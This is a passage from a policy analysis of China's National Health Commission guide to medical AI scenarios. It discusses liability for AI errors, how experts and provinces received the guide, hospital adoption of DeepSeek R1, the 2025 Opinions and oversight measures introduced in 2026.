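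The defence of the Guide is fairly strong for patient data, online prescribing and imaging software, because other rules impose real duties there. It is much weaker for robot acupuncture, AI counselling and the profiling of pupils. These entries go furthest in removing the professional, and the rules that protect the doctor's role barely cover them. The NHC could have fixed much of the problem by adding one sentence to each entry that named the person who must confirm the result.

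### Who answers for an error

A patient harmed by AI can bring a claim under ordinary medical liability law. Wang and Zhou set out three main grounds for a claim under China's Civil Code.

| Ground | What went wrong | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect in a medical product caused harm, even if the producer was not careless | The producer, though the patient can also claim from the seller or hospital |
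| Treatment liability | The hospital or its staff gave negligent care | The hospital, which can recover money from staff for intentional harm or gross negligence |
| Failure to inform | Staff did not explain risks and alternatives or obtain consent when required, and the patient suffered harm | The hospital |

Product liability looks attractive to patients because they don't have to prove carelessness, but proving a defect in AI software is difficult. Technical standards suit products that stay the same, and AI software may change as its developer updates it. Wang and Zhou propose asking whether the software performs as well as a "rational algorithm" should. They concede that a fair comparison, either with other software or with human doctors, is hard to find, and fall back on whether the developer chose its data carefully, warned hospitals about the software's limits and monitored the product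 after sale. The Guide would be little help to a court here because it contains no performance standard.

Wang and Zhou expect most claims over a misdiagnosis involving DeepSeek to fall on hospitals and doctors. The model gives advice and the doctor makes the final diagnosis, so the question is whether the doctor acted reasonably. Defining AI's role as "assistance" therefore also affects who pays, because the developer of a product that is clearly only an aid can more easily argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

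Doctors could be blamed for trusting the software or for ignoring it. With lung nodules, a doctor might be negligent for accepting the software's result without re-examining a suspicious spot, or for keeping to an older treatment out of caution when the software suggested a better one. Wang and Zhou argue that courts should leave doctors room for judgement. Under their standard, a doctor who disagreed with the software would not be negligent if a considerable number of respected colleagues would support the decision, even if it later proved wrong.

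In one court case, a hospital used a surgical robot to locate lesions in a patient's brain and place electrodes in the skull, but the consent form did not mention the robot. The court held that the hospital had failed in its duty to explain the risks, depriving the family of the chance to choose a less invasive option. Placing electrodes in the brain is far riskier than running software on an existing scan, so the ruling does not mean that patients must consent to every use of AI. Wang and Zhou think doctors should tell patients about AI in their diagnosis, but they find no clear legal standard for how much doctors must disclose.

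They also found no published Chinese judgment on harm from medical AI software. A detailed news story about a family seeking 3 million yuan over an AI misdiagnosis, in a Beijing trial in March 2025, turned out to be fake. The lack of judgments is weak evidence that the software is safe, because patients may not know that AI was used in their care and some disputes never reach a court.

The standard of the reasonable doctor is hardest to apply where no doctor takes part. A patient injured by the acupuncture robot could claim that the machine was defective or that the clinic had failed to maintain it or train its staff. A pupil wrongly labelled as a risk by the system in entry 44 would find it harder to bring a claim. A school is not a medical institution, so the family would probably have to rely on privacy law and the general law on harm.

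## How the guide was received and used

### First reactions

Chinese experts welcomed the Guide and directed most of their warnings at medical AI in general. In December 2024, a month after its release, Cao Yanlin told Li that it was the most comprehensive set of scenarios so far. He also said that AI should support doctors' decisions but not make decisions for them, a distinction that many of the 84 entries leave vague. He argued that doctors who relied entirely on the software would be giving up their role. Diagnoses would then become too standardised, doctors would overlook what was unusual about a patient, and some patients would be misdiagnosed.

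Cao wanted companies that obtain records from hospitals to define how they would use and protect the data. He also wanted hospitals to follow the principle of informed consent in research, but would allow exemptions for the lawful use of older records. This exception is large because developers train much of their software on existing records.

Cui Weinan praised the Guide for covering a patient's whole path through hospital, but thought the main difficulty was combining data from many departments. He asked for strong anonymisation, secure storage and ethical standards for collecting data, and wanted patients and doctors to know where the data goes. The Guide contains very little of this, but Li's report does not present either man's advice as criticism of the Guide.

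State media emphasised the doctor's role. According to Xinhua's *China embraces AI-assisted healthcare with caution*, "assistance" is the dominant word in the Guide and the human doctor keeps the final decision. This overstates the doctor's role in the text, since some entries mention no professional at all. You Mao, deputy director of a research centre under the NHC, was more reserved in the same article, saying that Chinese research on AI devices was mostly about imaging, that algorithms for decision-making remained largely undeveloped, and that good data were scarce. The Guide nonetheless encourages decision support (entries 3 to 5) as readily as imaging.

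Lawyers have found the Guide useful for its definitions. In the China chapter of Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), the law firm Fangda Partners points out that Chinese law does not define "healthcare AI systems", while the Guide does define particular uses. A company could use an entry's wording in a contract, but not to determine whether its product is a medical device.

*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the Guide a clear blueprint and suggests what a language model could do for many of its uses. It includes meridian testing but does not discuss how anyone would check the results. One of the authors' affiliations is a company that develops AI systems for hospitals.

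Direct criticism of the Guide is hard to find in Chinese or English. English-language accounts mostly summarise it for companies. The Guide is a list that imposes no obligations, so few people have a reason to object to it.

The closest thing to criticism came almost two years later, in an essay that did not name the Guide. Gan Ge, who heads the NHC's hospital management institute, argued in the People's Daily that using AI in health governance takes more than building platforms and developing scenarios (*推动人工智能更好赋能卫生健康治理*, 2026). He wanted officials to judge AI by whether it improves care, uses resources better and controls costs, and he warned against building systems that hospitals then hardly use. He also called for human review, traceable responsibility and a way to dispute and correct errors. He was writing about the management and supervision of hospitals, but the same demands would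 also suit most of the Guide's 84 entries.

### Provinces and hospitals

The clearest official use of the Guide is in Xinjiang, where the regional Health Commission based its plan for 2026 to 2028 on both the Guide and the 2025 Opinions. Several of the plan's projects appear in the Guide but not among the applications in the Opinions: drafting medical records, surgical robots, vaccination reminders and the digital preservation of famous TCM practitioners' methods. This overlap suggests that officials worked from the Guide's list, though they could have found these ideas elsewhere.

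The commission also gave hospitals incentives to adopt AI, which the Guide does not offer. Hospitals that qualify as AI "demonstration institutions" receive funding, and clinical departments that do well with AI get priority when they apply for "key specialty" status. The commission encourages hospitals to rent systems or buy them as a service, and tells public hospitals to avoid small, duplicate projects. On safety, those who authorise a use of data and those who operate the system are both responsible. Hospitals must also have procedures for approval and tracing, and hold regular emergency drills.

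Heilongjiang, in the north-east, has gone further by setting numerical targets for 2027. The People's Daily report *黑龙江出台医疗卫生领域人工智能应用工作实施方案* (Fang, 2026) lists them as at least 20 scenarios that other places can copy, five provincial demonstration hospitals, and AI systems for diagnosis and patient services in every public hospital at secondary level or above. The five departments behind the province's plan are the provincial counterparts of the five bodies that issued the 2025 Opinions, so the Opinions are a more likely model for it than the Guide, although the plan also uses the word "scenario".

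Shanghai and Beijing had reasons besides the guide to promote medical AI. Shanghai Municipality (2025) opens its plan for 2025 to 2027 with the national "AI+" initiative. The Beijing municipal government's drafting note for its own plan, *关于《北京市加快推动“人工智能+医药健康”创新发展行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*, gives as background the call for "AI+" action at the Communist Party's Central Economic Work Conference in December 2024. That call carries far more political weight than the guide, which is a reference list from a ministry's general office.

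In January 2026, Yang and Lu wrote in the People's Daily that local innovation had put the Guide's scenarios into practice, and they gave particular hospitals as examples. At Jinan Central Hospital, a chatbot asks parents about a child's symptoms and medicines before the consultation, and the paediatrician can import the answers with one click (entry 10). Beijing Tiantan Hospital analyses stroke scans in as little as three minutes and reports that this has halved the time needed for decisions before surgery. West China Hospital in Chengdu uses AI for follow-up (entry 12) in 43 clinical departments. By 24 November 2025, its system had made 793,000 automated calls and recorded 500,000 patient contacts. One patient may account for several contacts, and the figures do not show whether the calls caught any complications.

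Yang and Lu do not quote any hospital saying it started a project because of the Guide, and they give no starting dates for these three. Some uses certainly predate the Guide. Hou Dailun, head of medical imaging at Beijing Chest Hospital, says in China Daily's *AI takes on rising role in healthcare* (2025) that his department has used lung-nodule software since 2020. Reading one patient's scan used to take him more than 20 minutes, and the department now handles about 600 patients a day. The software still raises false alarms and judges a nodule's risk less accurately than a radiologist, so doctors must check and sign every report.

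### DeepSeek and the question of cause

The fastest change in Chinese hospitals after November 2024 followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025. Lv and colleagues searched the official WeChat accounts of China's 20 top-ranked hospitals up to 20 March, and their table lists R1 at 14 of them. They could not identify a DeepSeek version at the other six, though two of those, Ruijin and West China, had developed their own medical models. WeChat announcements are evidence that hospitals installed a model, but not that many doctors used it.

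Wang and Zhou report at least 830 adopting hospitals for June 2025, about 2% of China's roughly 38,000. Adoption was concentrated in top-tier hospitals, and cost is one likely reason. Lv and colleagues estimate that the full version of R1, with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), costs at least 2 million yuan a year to run. A reduced version with 32 billion parameters costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan. Of ten other early adopters in their survey, all secondary or tertiary hospitals, eight chose reduced versions.

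The release of R1 explains the timing of this deployment better than policy does, although Lv and colleagues call it "policy-driven" and cite the Guide. Policy probably had more influence on how hospitals installed the model than on when they did so. Nearly all the surveyed hospitals that reported a method kept the model on their own servers, which Lv and colleagues attribute partly to government requirements and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records.

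The Guide may still have helped managers justify particular uses of R1, such as drafting medical records (entry 15). Showing that the Guide caused adoption would require something like purchasing documents that cite it, or adoption figures from before and after November 2024 for uses that did not depend on DeepSeek. Neither Lv and colleagues nor Yang and Lu offer such evidence.

The speed of adoption also drew objections. Lv and colleagues found that hospitals lacked clear guidance on choosing a version and could not be sure of a return on their money. They also doubted that hospitals needed expensive hardware, since they said 90% of routine medical tasks involve processing text.

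The most detailed response was *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an expert consensus on deploying DeepSeek in medical institutions. The Shenzhen Health Commission dates its release to 29 March 2025, less than ten weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model came out. Cao Yanlin and five others drafted it with help from specialists at leading hospitals and universities, and from staff of companies such as JD Health and Lenovo, which stood to gain from wider use of AI.

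The consensus covers what a hospital does before, during and after installing a model. The assessment before installation includes a check by the hospital's ethics committee for unfair effects, such as missed diagnoses in a patient group that was rare in the training data. During installation, the hospital tests the model on real cases from varied patients, and staff have to pass an assessment before using it in clinical work. Afterwards, the hospital compares the model's diagnoses with a reliable standard such as pathology results, watches for data leaks and falling accuracy, and keeps a plan for returning to manual work if the system fails. Because the model can make things up, qualified staff must confirm its output, and the consensus urges particular care with prescriptions, treatment plans and signed records.

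This document covers much of what the Guide leaves out, including consent when hospitals collect patients' data. It also has two weaknesses. It lets each hospital set its own pass mark for accuracy, and it says DeepSeek can recognise tumours and fractures on X-rays and CT scans, although DeepSeek's R1 model works only with text. A hospital that took this claim literally might expect R1 to do the job of approved imaging software.

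### What the 2025 Opinions added

The 2025 Opinions are the government's fuller policy on medical AI. The National Health Commission and four other bodies published them on 4 November 2025, with a date of 20 October. The Opinions do not mention the Guide, but their 24 applications cover many of the same uses.

| Direction | Applications | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 4 | Help with diagnosis and prescriptions, care of chronic disease |
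| Clinical care | 3 | Imaging, decision support for specialists, rehabilitation robots |
| Patient services | 2 | Booking, questions before a consultation, referrals |
| TCM | 3 | Decision support, tracing of herbs, diagnostic devices |
| Public health | 3 | Outbreak warnings, emergency response, psychological screening |
| Research and teaching | 3 | Research tools, health education, drug discovery |
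| Sector governance | 3 | Hospital management, official supervision, emergency care |
| Health industry | 3 | Health advice services, medical equipment, data and software |

Some of the Guide's odder entries, including hospital parking, meridian testing and insurance underwriting, no longer appear. Nurseries, which have six entries in the Guide, are covered together with elderly care in one short sentence.

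The Opinions differ from the guide mainly in setting deadlines. By 2027, the five bodies want AI support for primary-care doctors, decision support for specialists and AI services for patients to be in wide use. By 2030, support for primary-care doctors should reach almost every primary-care institution, and hospitals at secondary level and above should generally use AI for imaging and clinical decisions. The Opinions give no percentages for "wide" or "generally", but provincial officials can no longer treat adopting AI as optional.

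Part 4 of the Opinions deals with oversight. The five bodies say they will grade medical AI by its users, purpose and risk, and write assessment standards on that basis. They plan to test large models for quality of care, privacy and data security, and to monitor AI after hospitals start using it. They also promise a system for authorising use of clinical records and a "negative list" for data, which normally means a list of what is forbidden or restricted. Ethics rules and an emergency response system appear elsewhere in the text.

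The Opinions address real gaps in the Guide, but only as plans for future work. A hospital that read Part 4 in November 2025 would have learned that its chatbot would get a risk grade, but not which grade or what would follow from it. The Opinions do not mention informed consent or state that the doctor makes the final decision. China Daily reported the NHC as saying that the policy treats AI as "an enabler instead of a replacement", but the Opinions contain no such rule.

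The Opinions increase the pressure to adopt two of the Guide's most worrying uses but don't specify a human check for either. They promote acupuncture and massage robots together with rehabilitation robots, and aim for AI rehabilitation services in every rehabilitation hospital and in the rehabilitation department of every tertiary general hospital. They also call for AI screening, warnings and follow-up for psychological problems, with a focus on students.

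In December 2025, the National Health Commission and 12 other bodies issued a separate plan for children's health that may help with the second of these. It calls for stronger protection of pupils' privacy in psychological assessment, and for every school to have a full-time or part-time mental-health teacher by 2030. The plan does not regulate AI profiling, but it would give each school an adult responsible for pupils' mental health.

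Companies worried more about who would pay. According to a machine-generated summary of Caixin's *China Unveils Ambitious Plan to Weave AI Into Healthcare System* (2025), Cheng Guohua, chairman of a medical AI company in Hangzhou, praised the policy's clear direction and asked for an equally clear policy on payment. The Opinions only encourage local governments to develop a payment policy.

### Developments in 2026

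The State Council, China's cabinet, raised the status of the subject in July 2026. Its health plan for 2026 to 2030, *国民健康“十五五”规划* (2026), names digital and intelligent transformation and cooperation between Chinese and Western medicine as the two forces that should lead the health system's development.

Primary care has made measurable progress towards the 2030 target. In September 2026, an NHC official gave figures for August, reported in Yicai's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026). Decision support for general practitioners, the use in entry 4, had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in the four cities that rank as provinces. That is about a third of China's roughly 2,800 county-level areas. The official did not define coverage, and a county may count even if only some of its clinics use the software. AI management of patients had reached 578 counties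 and districts in 16 provinces, plus 14 districts in the four cities.

The Opinions also call for national pilot bases, where developers can test medical AI before wider use. Guangdong has had one since July 2025. *国家人工智能应用中试基地（医疗领域）形成84个垂类模型矩阵* (Cai, 2026) reports that the base now has 84 specialised models for clinical care, public health and services to the public. The Guide also has 84 scenarios, but the match appears to be a coincidence.

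How to pay for medical AI remained unsettled two years after the Guide. In November 2026, the national health insurer and the Guangxi government held the final of a contest for imaging AI that drew 1,332 teams. Huang and Peng (2026), in Xinhua's *AI赋能医保影像 推动“人工智能+健康”创新发展*, report that strong entries can receive up to 3 million yuan in research funding. Guangxi's insurance officials were still only planning to study how to price mature diagnostic products and to explore whether insurance could pay for them.

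The year's clearest new safeguards were ethical guidelines from the medical branch of the national science ethics committee. The science ministry announced them in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026). Researchers must obtain informed consent, and participants can withdraw it at any time. Nobody may use an AI result as the final diagnosis, which is left to doctors. The guidelines also forbid developers from exaggerating how well a model performs. Entry 1 of the Guide has no such plainly worded safeguards, but these apply to research on medical imaging, which already had the strictest approval rules.

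Medical AI that does not count as a medical device has fewer safeguards. As of August 2026, Chambers found no dedicated system for monitoring it, nine months after the government had promised in the Opinions to monitor AI in use.

Meanwhile, doctors had begun to make such tools themselves. Liu Yingying (2026), in *从“用AI”到“造AI” 智慧医疗如何重塑广州医生工作日常？*, describes a platform at Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center in Guangzhou that lets doctors build AI assistants without programming. They describe the task, choose a model and link patient data. By June 2026 the hospital had 168 of these assistants. One writes educational material that a doctor reviews before it goes to the patient's phone. Another checks doctors' orders against clinical guidelines and suggests further tests when it detects a risk of anaemia. A hospital engineer said that a new function used to take the IT department months and that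 doctors could now make one themselves. Building tools this quickly leaves much less time for the testing and ethics review that Cao and his fellow drafters recommended.
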